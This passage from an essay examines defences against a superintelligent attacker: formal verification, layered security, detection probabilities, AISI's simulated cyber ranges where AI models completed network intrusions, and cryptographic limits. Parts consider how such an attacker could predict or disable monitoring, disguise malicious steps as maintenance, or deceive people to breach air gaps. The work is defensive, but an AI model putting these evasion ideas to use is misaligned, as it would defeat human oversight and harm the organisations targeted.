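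The author could also attack whatever connects the proof to the program. The Ethereum Foundation lists what people still have to trust in one verification project, including the specification of the processor, the tools that translate the code into Lean, and any axioms the theorem relies on. An axiom is a statement that the checker accepts without proof, so a dishonest author could add a false one. *libshrincs* (2026), which presents a digital-signature library with a machine-checked security proof, describes a single command that protects against this by rejecting unfinished proofs and checking that every axiom behind the main results is on an approved list.

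A dishonest author could also prove one program correct and deliver another. Even honest developers find it hard to rule out this mismatch. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners, produces cryptographic evidence that a particular AI model wrote a particular reply. It exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and working code, and the team doesn't promise that all three match, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Somebody has to compare the three by hand. Proofs about machine code largely avoid this problem, because a company can run exactly the file that the proof describes.

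### Reading the specification

Once AI writes the proofs, people spend most of their time on the specifications. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how the company used Claude to formalise a cryptography paper. Most of the human work went into the definitions and theorem statements, which people had to review over dozens of iterations. The company says a whole cryptographic protocol can require someone to check a thousand lines of Lean. The review was still much easier than checking every argument in the paper by hand.

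A reviewer checking the security argument in *libshrincs* can concentrate on a few hundred lines, which define what counts as forging a signature and state what the proof assumes about the underlying hash functions and what the theorem claims. A few careful people could read those lines in a day or two.

It is easier to state what needs to be proved in mathematics than for a complex system such as a hospital's billing system, because no shared library states what the billing system should do. Fermat's Last Theorem fits in a sentence, and Lean's shared mathematics library contains a statement of it. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* reports that a tool confirmed Claude had proved that same statement.

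A web browser shows how the difficulty grows. "The browser never reads memory it isn't entitled to" is easy to state, and a proof of it would rule out a large class of attacks. "One website can't read another's data" is also easy to state, but it is too strict, because websites deliberately share images, payments and logins. A precise rule would have to define each exception, and an attacker would look for exceptions that are too broad. A full specification would also have to define how every web page should behave, which web standards describe in thousands of pages of ordinary English.

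Cloud services have a similar problem. According to Thoughtworks, Amazon has used the specification language TLA+ to check the design of its DynamoDB database, including how the database copies data and recovers from faults. But programmers can still make mistakes when they turn a correct design into code. And even a perfectly verified service will publish a customer's files if the customer has set them to public by mistake, because the service is supposed to enforce the customer's settings.

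Nobody has a complete description of a whole organisation from which to start a proof. The company that signs updates might want to prove that customers never receive an unapproved one. It would have to define "approved" consistently across the signing server, the build tools and the customers' computers. Some of its older programs might also be impossible to verify in their current form. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* points out that old languages such as COBOL, which many organisations still use, may lack the mathematical definitions and tools that a proof needs.

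AI can write specifications too, but then people have to check that they are right. Suppose a large system needs 100 specifications, and an AI has a 98.8% chance of getting each one right, which was Claude's success rate on the CLEVER exercises by the more generous measure. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is only about 30%. Anthropic's study of logic bugs also suggests that models are worse at working out rules than at using them.

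People can sometimes avoid writing a new specification. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, a tool could generate the specifications automatically because a translation is correct if it means the same as the original. A company could likewise replace an old C program with a memory-safe one and prove that both give the same answers to every valid request. This would remove memory errors but keep every logic bug, because the old program would be the specification.

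Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that the startups &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence hope to verify the world's software with AI and Lean. He adds that someone must first define how each application should behave, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will soon prove a whole browser secure in every sense, but a defender can start with much narrower properties. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked formal verification of security properties ninth in importance among their priorities. They wanted it to prevent specific dangerous actions, such as an AI system copying data out without permission. A rule like that might take a page to state, while a full specification of the system would take thousands.

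### Borrowed ability

A defender who uses AI this way is still less capable than a superintelligence, and may be unable to find the proof or even follow it. But they only need to understand the specification and have good reason to trust the checker, the model of the hardware and the tools that connect them to the running program. If Ruthenis is claiming that weaker defenders must lose because they can't search as well as the attacker, this is a strong reply, because the defender can have an AI do the search and then check the result.

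The October work also weakens the claim that proof is too expensive for ordinary software, but only for simple properties of separate libraries. RBC-Ukraine reports that Anthropic expects better models and reusable proofs to cut the cost of verifying critical components considerably, so cost is still an obstacle. Nobody has proved the important security properties of a complete browser or cloud service, and it's unclear whether people could agree on what those properties are. Ruthenis may be right about systems of that size for many years.

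Where a proof exists, a lead in AI helps the attacker much less than it does in a search for bugs, because a proof doesn't become weaker when better models appear. If last year's model proved that no input makes a decompressor write outside its memory, a far better model won't find such an input, provided the code hasn't changed and the assumptions still hold. The defender's AI can therefore be much weaker than the attacker's, as long as it can finish the proof before the attack.

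## Layered defences and the chance of detection

It will be years before most software is proven secure, so defenders try to arrange their systems so that a single flaw isn't enough to compromise them. If an attacker took over the approval page of the company that signs software updates, five kinds of protection could still limit the harm.

| Protection | What the company does | What it stops | What gets past it |
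|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Gives the page permission to submit approvals and nothing else | The page reading the key | False approvals |
| Separation | Runs the signing program on its own machine | A takeover spreading from the page to the key | Attacks through the messages between the machines |
| Diversity | Requires a second signature from a server with different software | One flaw producing both signatures | A mistake that both servers share |
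| Monitoring | Compares each signature with the employees' own records | An intruder staying for months | Harm done before anyone responds |
| Recovery | Keeps offline backups and a way to cancel the key | Lasting loss of the service | Theft of a secret, which no backup can undo |

### What five layers are worth

If an attacker must pass $L$ layers and passes each with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of passing them all is $p^L$. On that assumption, five layers that each stop only 90% of attempts ($p = 0.1$) would together let through $0.1^5$, or one attempt in 100,000.

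Now suppose that 5% of attacks defeat every layer at once through a weakness they share, such as the same operating system. The attacker's chance becomes

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.1^5 \approx 0.05,$$

which is 5,000 times higher. Adding another fifty layers would leave it at about 5%, so the company should work on the shared weakness first. An attacker who already knows about that weakness will use it every time, and then the layers count for nothing.

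The result also depends heavily on the attacker's skill. If $p$ is 0.9, the attacker gets through five independent layers 59% of the time, and the company would need 110 such layers to bring the chance back down to one in 100,000.

### Programs that fail together

One way to avoid shared weaknesses is to have several teams write the same program separately, run all the versions, and accept the majority's answer. Engineers call this N-version programming. It applies the idea of duplicate hardware to software, and its benefit depends on the versions failing independently.

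*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions from the same specification, and each version went through a million tests. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the individual versions were extremely reliable, but that several failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded software, quotes the original paper's conclusion, which rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

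People working separately can still make the same mistake. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes such failures to common design strategies, similar reasoning, and ambiguous specifications that programmers read the same way.

Some inputs are also simply harder than others. Let $\theta(x)$ be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input $x$. Two programmers who work independently both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$, so over all inputs the average chance that both fail is

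$$E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term is the chance that both versions fail if their failures are independent. The second is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 99% of inputs never cause a failure, and each version fails on each of the rest with probability 10%. A single version then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million, but they actually do so on one in 10,000.

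Even so, the second version has cut failures by a factor of ten. This fits later work by Les Hatton, which showed that several versions can still bring useful gains in practice, according to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Knight and Leveson themselves wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had tested only the assumption of independence.

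The gain is less reliable against an attacker, who can send only hard inputs. In the example, each hard input has a 1% chance of defeating both versions. If there are 500 hard inputs and their failures are otherwise unrelated, there is a 99% chance that at least one defeats both, and a good enough attacker will find it.

The company can improve its odds by refusing to sign unless all versions agree. An attacker then needs an input that makes every version wrongly accept it, since crashing one version only blocks updates. Requiring agreement doesn't help if every team has misread the specification in the same way. Using several AI models to write the versions would make diverse versions much cheaper to produce, but the models might share misreadings too.

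Protections that work in different ways are less likely to share a flaw. For example, a flaw in the signing program can't add a network cable that the company never installed.

### Counting the chances of being noticed

Layers also force an attacker to take more steps, and each step is a chance to get caught. If defenders notice each step with probability $q$, an attacker who takes $n$ steps stays unseen with probability $(1-q)^n$. With a 10% chance of being noticed at each step, an attacker has more likely than not been caught by the seventh step, and stays unseen through 20 steps only 12% of the time. Fairly poor monitoring therefore catches most long attacks. At 1% per step, however, the attacker stays unseen through all 20 steps 82% of the time.

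That calculation assumes that every step works the first time. An attacker whom nobody is watching can fail at a layer and try again until something works, so a $p$ of 0.1 per try eventually becomes certain success, provided the tries are independent. If being noticed ends the attack, the chance of getting through one layer unseen is

$$\frac{p(1-q)}{1-(1-p)(1-q)}.$$

For five layers, raise this to the fifth power.

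| Chance that a try succeeds ($p$) | Chance that defenders notice a try ($q$) | Chance of passing all five layers unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 1% | 62% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.4% |
| 90% | 10% | 56% |

Monitoring keeps a weak attacker from getting through the layers by repeated attempts. It helps much less against a strong attacker, who rarely needs more than one.

The value of $q$ depends on people as well as software. Suppose a monitor flags every malicious step but also raises 1,000 false alarms a day, and staff have time to investigate 50 alarms. If they pick at random, $q$ is about 5%, and a 20-step attack goes undetected 36% of the time.

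All of this fails if the attacker can predict or disable the monitoring. An attacker who knows which actions the company examines will choose others, so $q$ falls to zero and the attack stays unseen however many steps it has. An attacker who switches off the monitoring within three steps stays unseen 73% of the time instead of 12%. A company that trusts false records may also restore a backup made after the intruder arrived.

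If the company examines a random tenth of all actions and keeps the selection secret, even a superintelligence can't know which of its steps will escape examination. The company can also send its records to a separate machine that accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to delete old ones, and treat any gap in them as a warning. But someone who examines a malicious step still has to recognise it, and a superintelligence would presumably be very good at making its steps look like routine maintenance.

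### AISI's simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models carry out long attacks. It builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks for the models to break into.

One range, The Last Ones, is a corporate network with a planned attack route of 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attacker must find its way around the network, steal login details, move from machine to machine and finally take sensitive data from a protected database. AISI estimates the whole attack would take a person 20 hours.

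AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, completed 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The newer version of Mythos Preview also solved Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The December results in the table are for Zero Energy, a harder range.

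| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Runs completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | None |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
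| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalised for actions that would normally set off an alarm, so $q$ was zero. If defenders had noticed each step with probability 10%, even a flawless 32-step attack would have gone undetected only 3% of the time. Defenders might have a smaller effect in practice, since a model that expected them could choose steps that were harder to notice.

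Zero Energy is a much better test of layered defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a fictional research company whose network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and software on the machines checks for malicious activity. AISI did not plant a route through the network. The models started without any login details and had to gain control of the research section.

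AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. Both models devised and tested new techniques as they went, behaviour AISI hadn't seen on its earlier ranges.

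The range was easier than AISI intended because a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over the machines meant to block access. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections, which didn't work well in the simulation. Software monitored the range for attacks, but no person or AI responded to them, so the models could keep trying.

AISI built the range with a specialist security company, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber-defence agency, helped to review its security design. If a configuration mistake can disable a layer in a network built with that much expert help, ordinary companies probably have layers in their designs that don't work in practice.

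Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

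The results therefore show that current AI can get through a good set of conventional layered defences when nobody interferes. They leave open how much a good security team would change the outcome.

### Is security short of perfection any use?

In a forum discussion about formal verification, a commenter who had worked full-time in security for about 25 years argued that defences must be very close to perfect before they help much against a superhuman AI. Such an attacker would find very subtle bugs and target anything defenders had not hardened, so they would have to harden everything before the AI appeared.

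A researcher who works on programming tools disagreed, saying that taking over one application gives an attacker control of the whole machine less and less often. His example was SELinux, an addition to Linux that restricts what each program can do, even if the program has an administrator's powers.

The first commenter replied that skilled testers hired to break into an organisation's systems almost always succeed if they have reasonable time and few restrictions, and that years of improvements had made attacks take more effort without making them much less likely to work. Many administrators switch SELinux off because they find it inconvenient. SELinux is also part of the Linux kernel, so an attacker with a flaw there can defeat both at once. Sometimes the attacker doesn't need the rest of the machine, because the compromised application already holds the data.

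The point about the kernel is the strongest of these, because it describes the kind of shared weakness that makes the 5% calculation so bad for the defender. But the kernel is also where a proof would help most, since a verified kernel such as seL4 removes that weakness as long as its proof's assumptions hold.

Whether defences must be nearly perfect depends on what the attacker needs. Suppose a superintelligence can attack 1,000 organisations, each of which has a 90% chance of withstanding it, independently of the others. If it needs to breach only one, any one, it's practically certain to succeed. Raising each organisation's chance to 99% barely helps, because the attacker still has a 99.996% chance of breaching at least one. But if it needs to breach three particular organisations, the same improvement cuts its chance of success from one in 1,000 to one in a million.

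The commenter is therefore right about an attacker that just wants computers to run on, or a first foothold somewhere. The argument is much weaker for an attacker that must get into a specific laboratory or signing server. In that case, every improvement helps the defender, even if most of the world's computers remain easy targets.

Some security professionals are more optimistic about current threats. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that experts think established security controls can manage the emerging threat from AI agents. Zero Energy had many of these controls and was still compromised, but it had no team to respond.

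### Prevention and delay

The commenter also pointed out that people use "defence in depth" for two aims. Some want several barriers that could each stop the attacker completely, in case one has a flaw. Others only want each barrier to slow the attacker down. The commenter thinks a superhuman attacker defeats both approaches because it finds a flaw in every complete barrier and moves through the delaying ones faster than defenders can react.

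Delaying an attack is useful only if somebody responds during the delay, whereas a barrier that prevents the attack works without a response. On Zero Energy, the layers delayed GPT-6.2 Astra by a median of 15.4 hours, which achieved nothing because nobody was there to respond.

To estimate how much those hours could have helped, suppose an attack consists of 20 equally long steps, defenders have a 10% chance of noticing each one, and they cut the attacker off two hours after noticing. The defenders then stop the attack only if they notice it at least two hours before it finishes.

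| Length of the attack | Chance that defenders stop it |
|---|---|
| 42.6 hours (GPT-6 Astra's median) | 86% |
| 15.4 hours (GPT-6.2 Astra's median) | 83% |
| 5.3 hours (GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run) | 72% |
| 2.5 hours | 34% |
| 2 hours or less | 0% |

The number of steps and the chance of noticing are invented, so the table shows only how the attack's speed affects the defenders' chance of stopping it. Shortening the attack from 42.6 hours to 5.3 reduces that chance only slightly, but it falls almost to zero once the attack takes about as long as the response. If an automatic system could cut the attacker off within a minute, the defenders' chance of stopping a two-hour attack would return to 86%.

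The commenter doubts that automatic responses will work, because people have sold them for years without success and attackers can use them for their own purposes. He thinks such a system would need to be as clever as the attacker. That seems too strong for simple responses, since disconnecting a signing server takes no intelligence. The main difficulty is that an attacker could set off false alarms to keep the server disconnected. The signing company can tolerate an afternoon without updates, but a hospital can't disconnect its patient records as readily.

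A quick response also can't undo permanent harm. The company can restore deleted files and cancel a stolen key, but it can't recall customer data that an attacker has copied. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, warned after several incidents with AI models that detecting an incident afterwards "will not be enough".

Defenders can also build in a delay that the attacker's skill doesn't shorten. Customers' computers could wait 48 hours after the company publishes an update before installing it, which would give employees two days to notice an update that nobody had approved. Even an attacker who took over the signing server in five minutes would have to wait. But the delay would also hold up urgent repairs, and the NCSC now advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours.

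## Limits set by mathematics and physics

A 48-hour wait delays every attacker equally, however clever. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, two researchers at the American research organisation RAND, want to build defences on deeper limits of this kind. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, they hypothesise that reliable safeguards against a superintelligence are feasible because it would still face limits on computation, information and physical action.

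Mathematics and physics limit what any attacker can do, however intelligent. Stealing a terabyte over a network link that carries a million bits a second takes about 93 days. No signal travels faster than light, so if a door opens only when an unpredictable question is answered within 10 nanoseconds, the device that answers must be within 1.5 metres of the door. Some calculations take more steps than any computer could carry out.

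The term *primitive* here means a building block that rests on mathematics or physics. Protocols combine primitives, and people follow practices that keep the protocols usable. Even if a mathematical or physical limit protects a primitive perfectly, an attacker can still get in through a badly designed protocol or a careless practice.

### Alice, Bob and AIvan

In Vermeer and Heitzenrater's main example, Alice sends Bob a message that an AI called AIvan tries to intercept. AIvan's powers keep increasing, and Alice and Bob respond to each increase.

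At first AIvan can find stored keys, so Alice and Bob move their keys offline. They also put metal Faraday shielding around their equipment to block radio signals that AIvan could pick up. They switch to post-quantum algorithms, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. By the end, AIvan can invent new physics, and Alice and Bob rely on a truly random one-time pad.

Each layer is meant to make AIvan use more time, computing or energy, and to give defenders more chances to notice it. The paper doesn't claim that the layers make the message perfectly safe.

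Some of Alice and Bob's measures rest on mathematical or physical limits much more firmly than others. The one-time pad's secrecy has been proved mathematically. Shielding only weakens a signal, somebody has to measure by how much, and it stops working if Bob leaves the door open.

### A code that trying every key can't break

With a one-time pad, as in the earlier example of the two servers, every encrypted message $c$ is equally likely whatever the original message $m$ was, so $P(c \mid m) = P(c)$. By Bayes' rule,

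$$P(m \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid m)\,P(m)}{P(c)} = P(m).$$

Whatever AIvan believed about the message before it saw $c$, it has no reason to change its mind afterwards, except about the length.

The same method works with letters. Alice and Bob number them from A = 0 to Z = 25 and add a key letter to each letter of the message, going back to A after Z. Alice encrypts SIGN with the key DQXB and sends VYDO. AIvan tries every key.

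| Key | What VYDO becomes |
|---|---|
| DQXB | SIGN |
| ZYVV | WAIT |
| DFPZ | STOP |

A laptop could try all 456,976 four-letter keys almost instantly. But AIvan would get every possible four-letter message exactly once, with nothing to show which one Alice sent.

The theorem holds only if Alice and Bob meet four conditions:

- *The key is truly random.* If Alice's generator has as little randomness as the one in some of the faulty Coldcard wallets, AIvan can try every starting point. For a long message, probably only one of them gives readable text.
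- *The key is as long as the message.* A 128-bit key can turn a given 1,000-bit encrypted message into at most $2^{128}$ of the $2^{1000}$ possible originals, so AIvan could in principle rule out nearly all of them.
- *They use it once.* If Alice encrypts two messages with the same key, AIvan can combine the results to get $c_1 \oplus c_2 = m_1 \oplus m_2$. The key has dropped out, and if AIvan knows one message, it can work out the other.
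- *They keep it secret.* Anyone who copies the key can read the message.

A one-time pad also doesn't stop AIvan from changing a message. If AIvan guesses that VYDO means SIGN, it can shift the letters so that Bob reads STOP. Alice can prevent this with a tag. She and Bob share two more random numbers, $a$ and $b$, both smaller than a large prime $p$. Alice treats her message as a number $m$ below $p$ and also sends

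$$t = am + b \pmod p.$$

Bob does the same calculation and rejects the message if his tag differs. To replace $m$ with a different message $m'$, AIvan needs the tag $t' = t + a(m' - m) \pmod p$. It has seen $t$, but for every possible $a$ there is exactly one $b$ that would have produced that $t$, so every value of $a$, and therefore of $t'$, is still equally likely. AIvan's chance of guessing $t'$ is $1/p$, or about 1 in $3 \times 10^{38}$ if $p$ is close to $2^{128}$. Alice and Bob need fresh values of $a$ and $b$ for each message.

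This is practical for some uses. A terabyte of random numbers fits on a drive small enough to carry by hand, and would cover about 20 billion 128-bit answers between the company's two servers, including the tags. But it doesn't help strangers who meet online, because they have had no chance to exchange a drive.

### How long guessing takes

Most encryption uses a short key to encrypt a large amount of data, so an attacker with enough computing power could try every key and recognise the right one. AES, the standard cipher for such encryption, has keys of 128 to 256 bits.

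A 128-bit key has $2^{128} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values. A computer that tried $10^{18}$ of them a second would take $3.4 \times 10^{20}$ seconds, or about $10^{13}$ years, which is nearly 800 times the age of the universe. However, a trillion such computers would finish in 11 years. Nobody has the resources to build that many today, but a superintelligence might be able to acquire them.

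A 256-bit key comes much closer to a limit set by physics. Erasing one bit of information at temperature $T$ uses at least $kT \ln 2$ of energy, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. At 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of empty space, this is about $2.6 \times 10^{-23}$ joules. Suppose the attacker's computer is so efficient that it erases only one bit for each key it tries. For $2^{256}$ keys it needs

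$$1.2 \times 10^{77} \times 2.6 \times 10^{-23} \approx 3 \times 10^{54} \text{ joules}.$$

The Sun gives off about $1.2 \times 10^{34}$ joules a year, so the search would use the entire output of 25 billion suns over lifetimes of 10 billion years each. For a 128-bit key, the same calculation gives only about as much energy as the world's power stations generate in 45 minutes, so the energy limit protects only long keys.

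An attacker could in principle get around this limit, even for long keys. It applies to erasing information, so a computer that never erased anything could avoid it, though nobody knows how to build one on a useful scale. A quantum computer running Grover's algorithm could search $2^{256}$ keys in about $2^{128}$ steps. Mathematicians have proved that no quantum search can do much better if the problem has no structure to exploit. At $10^{18}$ steps a second, $2^{128}$ steps would again take about $10^{13}$ years.

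### The unproved part

These figures apply to an attacker who has to guess. Nobody has proved that there is no faster way to break AES. Proving that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse would also settle whether P equals NP, a major open question in computer science.

| Protection | Why an attacker should fail |
|---|---|
| One-time pad and one-time tag | Proved, if the keys are random, secret and used once |
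| AES and hash functions | Nobody has found a practical shortcut through their scrambling |
| RSA | Nobody has found a fast way for ordinary computers to factor large numbers |
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two post-quantum standards | Nobody has found a fast way to solve certain problems about lattices, even with a quantum computer |

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string from which the data is hard to recover. RSA and ML-KEM are *public-key* systems, which let strangers agree on a secret while an eavesdropper listens.

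AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) argues that a brilliant mathematician is much more likely to break public-key encryption than symmetric ciphers, in which both sides share a key. Public-key encryption needs a problem that is hard for everyone except the person who holds a secret, and people have found only a few, all of them highly structured. Functions that merely scramble data, as symmetric ciphers do, are easy to invent, so it would be surprising if one trick could break them all. The article quotes Schneier, who could imagine mathematically gifted aliens breaking all public-key cryptography but not all symmetric ciphers.

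The computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo used the name *Minicrypt* for a world where data can be scrambled in a way that is hard to reverse, but public-key encryption is impossible. Two strangers could no longer agree on a secret over a public channel. But a company could still sign its software updates, because signatures require only a hash function.

Before signing a single yes or no, the company chooses two random secrets, $x_{\text{yes}}$ and $x_{\text{no}}$, and publishes their hashes. It signs "yes" by revealing $x_{\text{yes}}$, which anyone can hash and compare with the published hash. To forge a "no", an attacker would have to find a value that matches the other hash. To sign a whole update, the company hashes the update to 256 bits and signs each bit this way, using a new pair of secrets for each.

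A superintelligent mathematician might find a fast way to factor numbers. In November 2026 rumours spread that an AI company already had one, but IlSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?* found no public evidence that anyone had used such a method on RSA-2048, the common 2,048-bit version. The article also explains that a method could count as efficient mathematically and still be too slow to use. For example, a method that takes $n^{10}$ steps for an $n$-bit number would need about 41 million years for RSA-2048 at $10^{18}$ steps a second.

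### What AI found in 2026

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported new attacks by Mythos Preview on several algorithms.

| Target | Best earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, the smallest version of a proposed signature scheme | $2^{64}$ operations | $2^{38}$ operations |
| AES-128 with 7 of its 10 rounds of scrambling | A 2013 method | 200 to 800 times faster |
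| LEA, a cipher for small devices, with 13 of its 24 rounds | $2^{86}$ operations | Under an hour on a desktop computer |

HAWK had survived two years of expert review before Mythos found a faster attack in about 60 hours. At a billion operations a second, the earlier attack on HAWK-256 would take 585 years and the new one less than five minutes. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but keeping the intended security would require doubling the key size, and HAWK's main attraction was its small size. HAWK's developers withdrew it from the US standards process the next day, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*.

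The AES result is far from a practical attack. The attacker still needs $2^{89}$ operations and must first get the victim to encrypt $2^{105}$ messages of the attacker's choice. Encrypting them at a billion messages a second would take about $10^{15}$ years. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) calls the AES result a small step and says the HAWK attack used only well-known tools, applied more thoroughly than anyone had before. A superintelligence could presumably also invent new tools.

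The AES result was also hard to check. Mythos found it in a week, but two researchers spent nearly a month convincing themselves it was correct. By contrast, anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it.

On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on structured lattices, which ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and extra algebraic structure makes the calculations faster. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the new attack exploits this structure, which earlier practical attacks did not, but gains an advantage only when the structured components are far larger than those in use.

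The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, estimated in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that using the new method to break even the weakest versions of the two standards at their present sizes would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations, vastly more than older attacks need. The method gains its advantage as each component grows, but the standards gain strength by adding components of a fixed size. The group still expects someone to improve the attack soon. It also mentions a separate, slightly faster attack on structured lattices that runs on ordinary computers and builds on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain problems are.

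According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic said its findings had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices and raised its confidence in unstructured ones.

Smaller RSA keys have become easier to break. In September, an Anthropic researcher set a record by factoring RSA-896 with Claude and idle graphics processors (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). Google DeepMind's AI agents then made attacks on 1,024-bit keys cheaper, though 2,048-bit keys remain secure, according to Kovacs (2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*).

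Quantum computers are the greater danger to RSA, because Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large one could factor numbers quickly. Mitchell's *New quantum study raises concerns for online banking security* reports that the estimated number of qubits (the quantum version of bits) needed to break RSA-2048 fell from 20 million in 2019 to under a million in 2025 and about 23,000 in October 2026. The last figure assumes a special kind of qubit and a calculation that takes about three days. Nobody has built such a machine, and the savings are only theoretical, but a superintelligence might be good at both the design and the engineering.

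These results fit the view that structured problems are more vulnerable. But they are only weak evidence that AES would withstand a superintelligence, because the models that failed to break it are much less capable.

Defenders can prepare without knowing which assumption will fail. CIRG recommends using the highest security level each application can support and combining schemes with different mathematical foundations into hybrids. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on one random key, $k_1$, through a lattice scheme and another, $k_2$, through an unrelated scheme, then encrypt with $k_1 \oplus k_2$. An eavesdropper who learns only $k_1$ knows nothing about the encryption key.

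Defenders should move to new encryption algorithms early, because an attacker can store encrypted messages now and read them when a method becomes available. New algorithms have historically taken 10 to 20 years to come into general use, according to a US government estimate cited by AI Frontiers. If AI produces a serious attack much faster than that, most systems will still be using the broken algorithm.

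### Have people already beaten these safeguards?

A critic of RAND's hypothesis objects that many of the safeguards it relies on have already failed against human attackers. Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, reached machines that were *air-gapped*, or not connected to the internet. Someone can carry a secret out of a Faraday cage, or trick the person who holds an encryption key. Slowing a network link may not help, because an attacker may need to send very little data.

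This is a strong objection to treating any of these measures as a guarantee, and it shows that little of the protection comes from the physical limit. The shielding blocks radio waves, but no law of physics stops someone from carrying a USB stick into the room. The point about slow links is right for a 256-bit key, which crosses a one-megabit-per-second link in about a quarter of a millisecond. It is wrong for a terabyte, which takes 93 days if the attacker can't compress it.

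The objection is weaker against Vermeer and Heitzenrater's actual claim that safeguards can make an attack slower, more expensive and easier to detect. Stuxnet crossed an air gap, but its makers still had to get the worm inside on a physical device. However, Vermeer and Heitzenrater would need to show that such obstacles would greatly hinder a superintelligence, which might pay or deceive someone to carry in a USB stick. Their summary gives no estimate of the added difficulty. As with the other layered defences, delaying an attack achieves nothing unless somebody is monitoring the system.

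The critic also points out that weapons, power stations, water supplies and vehicles worldwide would need protection, and that RAND's approach requires people to evaluate that protection repeatedly, which may take years they don't have. A superintelligence might also turn new science into weapons that encryption would do nothing to stop. These are good reasons to doubt that such safeguards could protect civilisation, but they don't show that a particular message or signing key is unsafe. The critic does see an advantage in defending the targets, because this works whether the AI is out of control or obeying someone malicious.

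### Does cryptography refute the claim?

Two people can use a one-time pad to keep a message secret from an eavesdropper of unlimited intelligence, because the eavesdropper can't extract information that the encrypted message doesn't contain. The proof doesn't rely on any unproved assumption about what is hard to compute. The one-time pad is therefore a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent attacker can always succeed.

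The strength of ciphers doesn't refute Ruthenis's claim about *complex* systems, because ciphers are simple. Adding letters is about as simple as a procedure can be, and even AES takes only a few pages to describe. The computers where Alice types the message and Bob reads it are complicated, and they contain the message in readable form. An expert quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* says that attackers very rarely attack even bad cryptography, and attack the implementation instead. Mythos Preview also found programming mistakes in several major cryptographic libraries before it found weaknesses in the algorithms. Hardware can also leak a key through timing even when the mathematics is sound.

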